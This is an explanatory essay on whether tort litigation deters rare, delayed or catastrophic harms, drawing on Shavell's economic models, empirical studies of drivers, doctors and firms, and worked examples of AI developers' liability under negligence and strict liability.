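# Can tort litigation deter harms that are rare, delayed or catastrophic?

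## How is the threat of a lawsuit supposed to make a firm careful?

The USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort, roughly, as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company they say caused the injury (the defendant), usually for money. A patient whose surgeon amputates the wrong leg can bring such a suit, and so can a homeowner whose new water heater bursts. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Judges built most of it case by case, and legislatures became involved later.

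The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, says that tort law serves to compensate people for wrongful injuries, punish those who inflict them, and deter conduct that may cause harm. Deterrence is the least obvious of these purposes because tort liability is ex post, meaning that the duty to pay arises only after harm has occurred. It can prevent an accident only if someone expects that they might have to pay and acts on that expectation beforehand. The theory of deterrence is therefore about how a firm decides what to spend on safety today, given that it might face a judgment later.

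### What the plaintiff has to prove

Most accident suits allege negligence, which makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Nearly all US states divide the claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. In *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2001) counted perhaps two exceptions.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some standard of care. A motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care, and a doctor owes patients the care that is customary in the profession. Breach means falling short of that standard, as when a driver looks at a phone instead of the road. The damage must be of a kind that courts recognise. They readily accept bodily injury and harm to property, but are much warier of claims for lost money alone. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would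 not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which in practice usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that sort of injury.

Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the loss. Suppose a factory's emissions raise the number of cancers in a town from three to four. The chance that the factory caused any given patient's cancer is 25%, so under the traditional rule it pays none of the four patients, although it caused one of the cancers. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, points out that a firm that expects this probability to stay below 50% has no legal motive to reduce the risk. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the loss. The factory would then owe each patient a quarter of the loss, a total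 equal to the loss from the one cancer it caused.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove breach. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, of which the use of explosives is the standard example. Negligence governs most other activities.

Product liability can be based on fault or be strict. In its strict form, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a "product" for this purpose, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Europe has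 moved further. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user) under its own brand liable without fault when the agent injures people, but not when it loses their money.

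A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to put the victim back where they were before the harm. Someone who suffered $3,000 of property damage would receive $3,000, plus sums for things that are harder to price, such as pain. For egregious conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter.

### The accident model

Economists model this as a choice of how much to spend on care. If a firm spends x, an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The aim is to minimize the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the spending that does so is written x*. At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

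Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives numbers for an accident that does harm of 100. The table adds what the injurer itself would pay under each rule, assuming the court requires moderate care in a negligence case.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
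| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. Moderate care still leaves a 10% chance of an accident, which is acceptable in the model because lowering it further would cost more than it saves. Without liability, the injurer would take no care, because it would have to pay for care but not for the harm from accidents.

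Strict liability fixes this directly by making the injurer pay h every time it causes harm. The injurer's own expected cost is then x + p(x)h, which is also the expected cost to society, so it minimises both by choosing x*.

Negligence also leads the firm to spend x*, but for a different reason. Suppose the court sets the standard of due care at x*. A firm gains nothing by spending more, because x* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it pays for every accident it causes, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. That sum is never lower than x* + p(x*)h, so it always exceeds x*. In the table, the firm compares costs of 15, 3 and 6 and picks 3. Because a firm that drops just below the standard goes from paying for no accidents to paying for all of them, a court can set damages somewhat too low under negligence and still get proper care, which it cannot do under strict liability. In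 1973, John Brown published the first formal proof that both rules lead to optimal care, building on less formal work by Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner.

The American judge Learned Hand set out something close to the negligence calculation in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). He held that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of loss P times its size L, or B < PL. Few courts calculate this explicitly, but Shavell claims only that they behave roughly as if they did, demanding more care when the danger is larger or easier to reduce.

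A court needs more information to apply negligence than strict liability. Under both rules it has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also find out what the firm did and work out what it should have done, which requires some knowledge of p(x). The negligence standard leaves out any behavior a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror; inside a company it might be how seriously managers take an engineer's warning. A strictly liable firm has reason to take care in these matters too, because it pays for any harm that results. Under negligence, firms that cannot predict how much care a court will require tend to take more than optimal care, to avoid being found negligent by mistake.

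### How much of the activity to carry on

So far the two rules produce the same care, but they differ in how they affect the amount of the dangerous activity a firm does, which economists call the activity level. For a haulier, this is the number of miles it drives, as opposed to how well its drivers drive.

In Shavell's extended example, each round of the activity, done with moderate care, costs 3 in precautions and causes 10 in expected harm. The first round is worth 40 to the injurer, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. A strictly liable injurer faces a cost of 13 a round and stops after two, which is also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care owes no damages and faces a cost of only 3 a round. The injurer therefore goes on to a third round, which is worth 9 to the injurer but adds 10 in expected harm to others. When the injurer is a manufacturer, the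 price of each unit under strict liability includes the harm that remains even after proper care. Under negligence the price leaves out that harm, so the product is too cheap and the firm sells too many.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the activity is when done properly. It hardly matters for mowing lawns but matters a good deal for blasting, and some legal scholars put frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in the same class as blasting. Gabriel Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider only whether a developer skipped a feasible precaution, so negligence law does not cover the decision to build a system whose dangerous behaviour nobody yet knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing such a system can itself be the careless act. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company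 breaches its duty of care by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His argument seems right about whether to release a system at all, but it is less useful for deciding how much of an activity a firm should do. Ramakrishnan himself grants that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians.

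Liability also matters more for some victims than for others. If customers know exactly how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, which gives firms a reason to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. Shavell shows that this incentive fails when buyers cannot tell a careful firm's product from a careless one's. People who don't buy from the firm, such as strangers living downwind of a plant, cannot put this pressure on it at all.

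### From harm done to money expected

In the basic model the firm pays h whenever it is liable. Real firms often pay less, or nothing, and what shapes their behaviour is the amount they expect to pay. For a firm that simply weighs averages, a 10% chance of owing $100,000 counts the same as a certain bill of $10,000. Putting the gaps between harm and payment into the model gives

**expected liability = p(x) × q × min(h, A)**

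where q is the chance that harm leads to a successful suit, A is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, A) is whichever of harm and assets is smaller. If the payment comes years after the decision, the firm also discounts it, since a dollar due in thirty years weighs less than a dollar due now.

Several things reduce q below one. Victims may never learn who hurt them, they may be unable to prove causation, or suing may cost more than it brings in. The estimates Shavell cites put the running costs of the tort system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. In his example, a harm of 100 would cost 200 to litigate, so no victim sues, and the firm ignores a precaution costing 1 that would have cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1%. Under negligence, q also depends on x, because a firm that meets the standard should win its case.

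A firm's payment is capped at A because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. A firm that cannot pay in full is called judgment-proof, and somebody else bears any loss beyond its assets.

The formula counts only money paid to plaintiffs. A suit can also damage a firm's reputation, and Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of empirical studies that found this risk deters companies more than the money they lose in court. When expected liability is low, then, the legal payment gives a firm little reason to be careful, but the firm may have other reasons.

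Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million, so the firm ought to buy it. Assume that liability is strict, that a successful suit is certain if the harm occurs, and that payment is prompt. A firm able to pay the whole $500 million will then buy the precaution, because its own expected liability also falls by $5 million.

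A firm with $80 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected liability from $1.6 million to $0.8 million. The firm won't spend $1 million to save $0.8 million, even though the precaution would prevent as much harm as before. Under strict liability, the firm would need more than $100 million in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost. A negligence rule would work better here, given a well-informed court that treats the precaution as due care. Spending $1 million would then relieve the firm of the entire $1.6 million in expected liability, so it would take the precaution.

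The incentive can also fail when a firm has enough money to pay any judgment. If only 15% of such harms end in a successful suit, the precaution saves the firm $0.75 million, so the firm again does not buy it.

### Rare, delayed, catastrophic

People often run these three difficulties together, since the worst imaginable accidents have all of them. They act on different parts of the formula.

Rarity makes p(x) hard to estimate, because a firm learns its risks largely from accidents. A small probability does not itself weaken the incentive, since a 1% chance of a $500 million loss is still an expected loss of $5 million, but the firm may misjudge that probability. If the managers in the example believe that the precaution cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, they will expect it to save only $0.5 million and decline it, even if the firm has ample assets and would certainly be sued. The law can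 weaken the incentive further, because courts sometimes refuse or cap damages for events so unlikely that no one could have expected them. Shavell shows that limiting liability like this leads to too little care.

Delay shrinks the present value of the payment. It often lowers q too, as records disappear and other possible causes accumulate. In a catastrophe, h can exceed A. Beyond that point, a disaster twice as bad costs the firm no more, because A is the most it can lose.

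A harm can be rare, delayed or too large for the defendant to pay for without being the other two. Asbestos disease took decades to appear, but it was common. A faulty water heater may burst only once in many thousands of installations, but the flood is immediate and the maker can easily pay for the damage. Whether a defendant can pay in full depends on its assets as much as on the size of the loss. A driver with $10,000 who does $100,000 of damage cannot, and accidents like that happen every day.

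## Does liability deter ordinary accidents, and what is lost when accidents are rare?

Courts find people negligent every day, though the simplest accident model predicts that they never will, because everyone will take due care to avoid paying. In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished two claims that economists and their critics had tended to conflate. The strong claim is that liability deters as thoroughly as the model predicts, and the moderate claim is that it prevents a meaningful share of careless conduct but leaves plenty more. After reviewing the evidence sector by sector, Schwartz rejected the strong claim and accepted the moderate one, though he admitted that much of the evidence was soft because it came from interviews and surveys. Later statistical studies have given the moderate claim mixed support for road accidents and rather little for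 hospital care.

### Drivers

From 1971, some US states adopted "no-fault" car insurance. Under this system, a driver's own insurer pays for their injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. If the threat of a suit makes people drive carefully, road deaths should rise when a state weakens that threat.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) tested whether limiting drivers' liability increases road deaths. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, controlling for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. Most states with no-fault laws, which limit injured people's right to sue, had made insurance compulsory at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia therefore compared no-fault states with others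 where insurance was compulsory but injured people could still sue. They estimated that limiting suits raised road deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Insurance itself also seemed to make drivers less careful, as each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths.

Quebec went further than any US state and abolished lawsuits for personal injury on the road. Schwartz reports two before-and-after studies, with estimated increases in fatal accidents of 7% and about 10%. The researcher who estimated the 7% rise attributed it mostly to changes in insurance pricing made at the same time, such as the end of higher premiums for teenagers.

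In *Does Tort Deter?*, a survey of earlier reviews, Van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) count six studies in which no-fault insurance increased fatal accidents, by 2% to 15%, and five that found no effect. They call this inconclusive, but the results lean toward an increase, since one would expect some of the eleven studies to find fewer deaths if no-fault made no difference. Driving is also a hard test for liability, because reckless drivers already risk being hurt themselves.

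### Doctors

Most research on medical malpractice uses tort reforms, state laws that make suits harder to win or worth less. A common one caps damages for pain and suffering. If liability improves care, patients should do worse after a state adopts a cap.

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) examined records of millions of US births from 1989 to 2001. They found that caps on damages increased caesarean sections and, in some versions of the analysis, complications of labour. Both fell when states reformed the "deep pockets" rule, which lets a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant, however small its share of the blame. That fits deterrence theory, since the reform stops careless doctors from leaving a rich hospital to pay their share. (Van Rooij and Brownlee report that caps reduced complications by 6%, but according to Currie and MacLeod's abstract, caps increased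 them.) However, in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012) found no association between bad birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the level of malpractice premiums.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital discharge records to study both damage caps and changes in the standard of care the law requires of doctors. Treatment seemed to improve where states raised the standard, but it did not detectably worsen where they relaxed it or capped damages. The improvement, which included fewer injuries to mothers, came in areas where care had been poor.

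The reviews are less encouraging. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. Of the 16 on obstetric care, nine found no link. Sage and Underhill (2020), in an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, accepted the review's conclusion but raised a problem of cause and effect. Twenty-one of the studies measured liability risk at least partly by the number or cost of claims, or by insurance premiums, and bad care increases all of these. A real deterrent effect could then go undetected, because the places with the most suits would also have the most mistakes.

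The newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), covers more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally did not harm patients. A hospital association paid for the work. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a null result may only mean that the estimate was too imprecise to show an effect. Among the exceptions, Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal safety incidents in hospitals after caps, though no more deaths. The most extreme case in the review is the US military, where doctors treating active-duty patients on bases cannot be sued for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found that these doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures, and that the immunity had no detectable effect on birth outcomes.

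The weak results in medicine are roughly what the theory predicts, because negligent doctors face little threat of liability. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite estimates that only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of claimants receive money. That puts q, the chance in the expected-liability formula that harm leads to a successful suit, at 1% to 1.5%. Even if every award covered the whole loss, a dollar of negligent harm would cost only about a cent in expected damages. Insurers pay those damages, and Schwartz notes that most doctors' premiums did not depend on their own record. We can therefore infer little from these results about what a strong threat would do.

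### Companies

Companies matter more than drivers or doctors for catastrophic harm, but there is less evidence on whether liability deters them. Schwartz's best statistical evidence concerns a 1908 federal law that made it easier for injured railway workers to sue. The law saved as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years, according to one study.

Studies disagree about how much product liability improves safety. In 1987, a consulting firm interviewed executives at 101 of the largest US companies, and over half said that the threat of liability had led them to add safety features. An earlier RAND study of nine large manufacturers described liability as a powerful influence on design, but Schwartz read its text as showing that only one of the nine had been much influenced. John Graham's case studies of cars found that verdicts had hurried manufacturers into design changes they would probably have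 made later anyway, but his regression on 38 years of road deaths found no sign that product liability had been a major help in reducing them.

Van Rooij and Brownlee consider the evidence conclusive in only one of their seven domains, the liability of company directors to shareholders. Seven studies found that directors behaved worse when insurance covered them against such suits, and one found that the insured directors' firms were more likely to overpay for acquisitions. The harm in these cases is financial, but the findings show that senior managers respond to the risk of personal liability.

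Ordinary people may hardly think about tort liability. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, described risky behaviour to about 700 first-year law students and asked how likely they would be to engage in it. Possible criminal penalties made a large difference to their answers, but possible tort liability made no significant difference. The study measured only stated intentions, and its results may not apply to companies, which often have lawyers to advise them against risky acts.

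### What the successes had in common

No study varies the conditions for deterrence one at a time, but the cases where liability seems to have worked resemble each other.

Frequent accidents lead to enough lawsuits for people to notice. Railways, for example, introduced hearing protection once hearing-loss claims became common. Frequent accidents also let insurers price the risk. In California, teenagers made up 7% of drivers in 1980 and were involved in nearly 17% of injury accidents. Expensive insurance helped reduce their share of drivers to 5% by 1990, and their share of injury accidents fell to 12%.

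People also knew what the law required. Patients who sue over a surgical tool left inside them almost always win, and by the early 1990s about a quarter of US hospitals had installed computer systems to track instruments. Two years after a Canadian court widened surgeons' duty to explain risks, only 26% of surgeons had heard of the ruling, but almost 60% of those surgeons had changed their practice.

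Liability costs also arrived while the person responsible was still in the job. Schwartz interviewed the risk manager of a supermarket chain that charged each store for its own liability costs and paid store managers a bonus based on profit. A manager who let fruit juice sit on the floor could lose money that year. The risk manager also said that senior executives usually found customer goodwill too vague a reason to approve a safety proposal, but usually agreed when shown a recent payout that the measure would have prevented.

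### When there has been no payout to point to

In the accident model, a low probability of harm does not by itself weaken the incentive to take care. But the model assumes that if a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster each year, someone in the firm knows that figure and weighs it proportionately.

People judge small probabilities badly. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told different groups that a chemical plant had a yearly chance of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally risky, although the odds differed by up to a hundredfold. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid real money for insurance. When the loss was unlikely, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected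 loss. People may therefore dismiss a small risk or dread it, and neither response matches the odds closely enough for the accident model to work as written.

One of Schwartz's own sources gives some reason to doubt his view that large institutions should be reasonably competent at assessing their own exposure to liability. In a survey of chief executives by the Conference Board, a business research group, 35% said their companies had made products safer in response to actual liability, and 19% in response to liability they anticipated. For redesigning a product, the figures were 33% and 13%. Only about 270 of 2,000 executives replied, and some firms may have had little liability to anticipate. Still, one would expect this gap if companies learn about liability mainly by being sued.

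Research on crime supports the same conclusion. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and that in some studies punishment began to deter only when its likelihood reached 25% to 40%. In the accident model, halving the chance of payment while doubling the amount leaves deterrence unchanged, but if people respond more to certainty, the same change weakens deterrence. Firms rarely choose to have accidents the way offenders choose to commit crimes, so the thresholds can't be applied directly to liability. But a manager who skips a precaution against a 1-in-10,000 accident is almost certain to face no penalty for it this year.

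A manager who skips the precaution will probably go an entire career without the accident happening. The chance of the accident over five years in the job is about 1 in 2,000, but the savings appear in every annual budget.

No one knows what precautions a court would require, either. Standards of care develop out of earlier cases and professional custom, and there are no cases about an accident that has never happened. Doctors often respond to a vague standard by ordering extra tests, because they expect to be sued sooner or later. A manager who doesn't expect the accident lacks that reason to take extra care. Insurers could in principle correct the manager's view by charging a premium that reflects the risk, but they have few past losses from which to estimate it.

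### Clean records and near misses

A long run without accidents is evidence of safety when accidents are common, but very weak evidence when they are rare. A plant with a 1% yearly risk of disaster has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one, while a plant with a hundredth of that risk has a 99.8% chance. Twenty years without a disaster therefore do little to show which of the two plants an operator is running. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 plant-years without a disaster.

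NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, wrote in an appendix to its report that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Hot gas had damaged the rocket seals on earlier flights, and officials had taken the safe return of those flights as a reason to keep flying. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, shuttles had flown 24 missions without a loss. If the true risk were 1 in 100, that would happen 79% of the time. Over the whole program, two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

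The damaged seals were near misses, events that did little or no harm but could easily have been catastrophes. People can see a near miss as a warning that the system almost failed or as proof that it worked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to see it as proof that the system worked. Participants judged the manager of a space mission much more favourably when luck had saved the mission than when the same decisions had ended in failure. People who knew of earlier near misses also chose riskier options than people who did not.

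Tort law does nothing to correct this, because a negligence claim requires damage and a near miss may have injured nobody. The firm receives no claim, and no lawyers ask to see its records. Organisations that face a steady flow of smaller claims can do better. The UCLA Medical Center, which largely insured itself, had an office that reviewed troublesome incidents, partly to prevent claims. It traced one medication error to a typing mistake in a chemotherapy protocol and another to two drugs with similar names in similar bottles. It then had the typo corrected and the bottles separated. Hospitals, however, make small mistakes all the time, which gives such an office many incidents to study.

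### Measuring accidents that do not happen

It is almost impossible to measure directly whether liability deters very rare disasters. Even with around 1,000 deaths per state per year, Cohen and Dehejia found that the effect of no-fault shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they narrowed their data to the four years around each change in the law.

Suppose 1,000 firms face strict liability and 1,000 similar firms face none. Each firm without liability has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster every year, and liability halves that chance. The two groups together would suffer about one disaster every seven years. Researchers would need nearly 70 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, which would take about 450 years. For many generations, they could not reliably tell a strong deterrent effect from none, so the lack of evidence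 that liability prevents catastrophes does not show that it fails to.

Researchers can study precautions without waiting for a disaster, by checking whether firms exposed to liability inspect more often, spend more on safety or withdraw dangerous products. Schwartz cites a study of the chemical industry which found that US firms greatly improved their storage of hazardous chemicals after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The firms acted partly from fear of massive tort liability and partly because new regulations required them to report what they were storing, which made them more aware of their exposure. One company's catastrophe can evidently make others more careful, but this effect comes only after the first catastrophe, and the case doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to fear of lawsuits rather than the regulations.

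More precautions also do not guarantee more safety. The military doctors ordered fewer tests when nobody could sue them, and mothers and babies did no worse. Counting tests would therefore have suggested a benefit from liability that patients never received. Similarly, evidence from minor accidents applies to disasters only if the same precautions prevent both. Lawsuits over slips and burns may lead a chemical company to prevent more of those injuries without making its storage tanks any safer.

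## Why does a firm that cannot pay in full take too little care?

When a disaster would cost more than a firm owns, its managers may have too little reason to prevent it, even if they judge the odds correctly. Shavell (1986) gave the standard analysis of such firms' behavior in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He pointed out that an injurer with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

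### Care and assets in Shavell's model

An injurer has assets A and could cause an accident that does harm h, where A is smaller than h. As in the basic accident model, taking care x lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Shavell treats care as effort, not money, so it does not reduce the injurer's assets. We also assume, for simplicity, that the injurer judges risks by their average loss and that victims always sue.

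Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets A are less than the harm h loses A after any accident. It therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, whereas the cost to society is x + p(x)h. At x*, the best level of care for society, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar but reduces the injurer's expected payment by only A/h of a dollar (ten cents if its assets are a tenth of the harm), so the injurer spends less than x*. An injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets until it reaches x* when assets equal the harm.

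Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard x* owes nothing. If it falls short, it faces the same costs as under strict liability, so its best choice is the care it would take under that rule. It therefore meets the standard if x* costs less than that lower level of care plus the expected loss of its assets. Injurers with assets above a certain threshold take proper care, and those below it take only as much as they would under strict liability. Shavell proved that this threshold is always lower than h. Negligence therefore leads to proper care over a range of assets where strict liability does not, because meeting the standard removes the whole expected payment, while extra care under strict liability only makes the payment less likely.

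In Shavell's accident table, introduced earlier, moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, moderate care saves the injurer 5% of its assets on average, which covers the cost only if it has assets of at least 60. Under negligence, moderate care saves the full 15%, so assets of 20 are enough. An injurer with assets of 40 would therefore take moderate care under negligence but none under strict liability, and one with 15 would take none under either rule. J. S. Summers had already compared the rules this way in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), using a simpler model without insurance.

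Limited assets also distort a firm's decision whether to carry on an activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it compares the plant's profits with the chance of losing only $100 million. A negligence rule doesn't correct this, because a careful firm pays nothing for the harm it still causes. We also can't expect such firms to insure themselves voluntarily. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets bought cover for a $100,000 harm, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

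### A $200 billion catastrophe

Ramakrishnan uses this theory to argue that negligence is a better rule than strict liability for AI catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of this is 2% without safety measures. The developer can choose among three safety regimes that reduce it. The table treats the price of each regime as its full cost and gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

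| Cost of safety regime | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

The $200 million regime is easily the best for society. Under strict liability the developer chooses the $10 million regime, because moving up to the $50 million one would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. The same move would reduce the expected harm to other people by $1 billion.

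Now suppose the rule is negligence and the court treats the $50 million regime as reasonable care. The developer complies, because it then spends $50 million and owes nothing, while falling short would cost it at least $60 million. The risk is half what it would be under strict liability. But if the court requires the $200 million regime, complying costs $200 million and falling short still costs only $60 million, so the developer chooses the $10 million regime, as it would under strict liability.

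Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, but his numbers support this only for the $50 million regime, not the $200 million one. He says the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the court's view of reasonable care tracks the reduction in risk. But however accurately the court measures risk, this developer will never spend more than $60 million to avoid liability, because it can always buy the cheapest regime and accept a 1% chance of losing everything it has.

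In this example, the developer would pose a 1% risk if courts required the precautions that are best for society, but only a 0.5% risk if they required less. Lowering the standard for everyone would still be a mistake, because a developer with $40 billion would meet the higher standard but would do only what a lower one required. Courts could in theory demand less of poorer defendants, but negligence law generally expects the same care of defendants regardless of wealth.

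A modest increase in the odds of escaping liability would not be a significant incentive for this developer, though Ramakrishnan argues that it would be because so much is at stake. At a 1% risk of disaster, raising the chance of winning in court by ten percentage points is worth $5 million to this developer. For a developer with nearly a trillion dollars, the same increase would be worth almost $1 billion. His argument is therefore much stronger for very large companies than for the one in his example.

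His point about company lawyers does not depend on exact sums. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following industry best practices for testing and safeguards may save the company from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can say only that those practices make a disaster less likely, which the engineers may have already told the leaders.

### Accidents that proper care would not have prevented

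In Shavell's model, a careless firm pays for every accident it causes. Actual negligence law is more lenient, because a defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, found that this defence can remove the whole advantage of the negligence rule.

It does so in the $200 billion example. Suppose again that the court treats the $50 million regime, which leaves a 0.5% risk, as reasonable care. A developer that buys only the $10 million regime runs a 1% risk, but half of those disasters would have happened even with reasonable care. Its chance of having to pay is therefore 0.5%, which makes its expected liability $25 million and its total cost $35 million. Complying costs $50 million, so the developer no longer complies. It might even escape liability if the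 court had only these odds to go on, because the chance that carelessness caused the disaster is exactly 50% and victims normally have to show that it is higher.

The next table shows the minimum assets a developer needs before it will adopt each of the better regimes. In the negligence rows, the court treats that row's regime as reasonable care.

| Rule | Assets needed for the $50 million regime | Assets needed for the $200 million regime |
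|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for every accident | $4 billion | $30 billion |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |

When the defence is available, the thresholds are the same as under strict liability. How often a developer could use it would depend on what investigators could reconstruct afterwards. The defence fails if they can trace a disaster to a test that the developer skipped. But victims have to prove causation, which helps the developer if nobody can explain why the system behaved as it did.

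### Limiting the size of a disaster

The safety regimes in the example make a disaster less likely, while other precautions, such as lifeboats on a ship, reduce the harm if one happens. Limited assets weaken the incentive to take harm-reducing precautions even more, because a firm that would lose all its assets either way gains nothing from reducing a $200 billion disaster to a $50 billion one.

A firm may even refuse a precaution that would reduce the damage to an amount it could pay. Suppose a developer with $5 billion faces a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, and a containment system costing $30 million would limit the damage to $4 billion. Without the system, the developer's expected liability is $50 million. With it, the developer's expected liability is $40 million, which brings its total expected cost to $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer would therefore not buy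 the system, even though the system would reduce expected harm by almost $2 billion. By Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's formula, the developer would need assets of $7 billion before it bought the system.

Negligence works better here, even if the developer raises the causation defence. If the court regards the containment system as reasonable care, a developer without one owes the $196 billion in harm that the system would have prevented. That is far more than the developer has, so its expected loss is still $50 million, and it will spend $30 million on the system to avoid that loss.

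Ramakrishnan's other example is of this type. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. He is right that strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release and that negligence does. But that incentive is at most 1% of the developer's assets, or less than $10 billion, while the riskier release adds $40 billion in expected harm. If the riskier release would earn an extra $15 billion, the developer would choose it even if it knew a court would find it negligent.

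### When the same money pays for care and for damages

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, but most corporate safety measures cost money, which leaves less for victims to collect. This effectively subsidizes care for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. If the accident happens, victims would have taken the safety money anyway, so a dollar spent on care costs the firm a dollar only if there is no accident. In 1990, T. Randolph Beard proved that such a firm may therefore take too much care, though firms with very few assets still take too little.

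The subsidy can reverse the ranking of strict liability and negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. Firms pay damages more often under strict liability, so the subsidy is larger.

The subsidy hardly matters for rare disasters, however, because it is proportional to the chance of an accident. At a 1% risk, it covers one cent of each dollar spent on safety. In the $200 billion example, it lowers the assets needed for the $50 million regime under strict liability from $8 billion to about $7.97 billion. The causation defence is a much more serious problem for negligence than the source of the safety budget.

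### Gambling for resurrection

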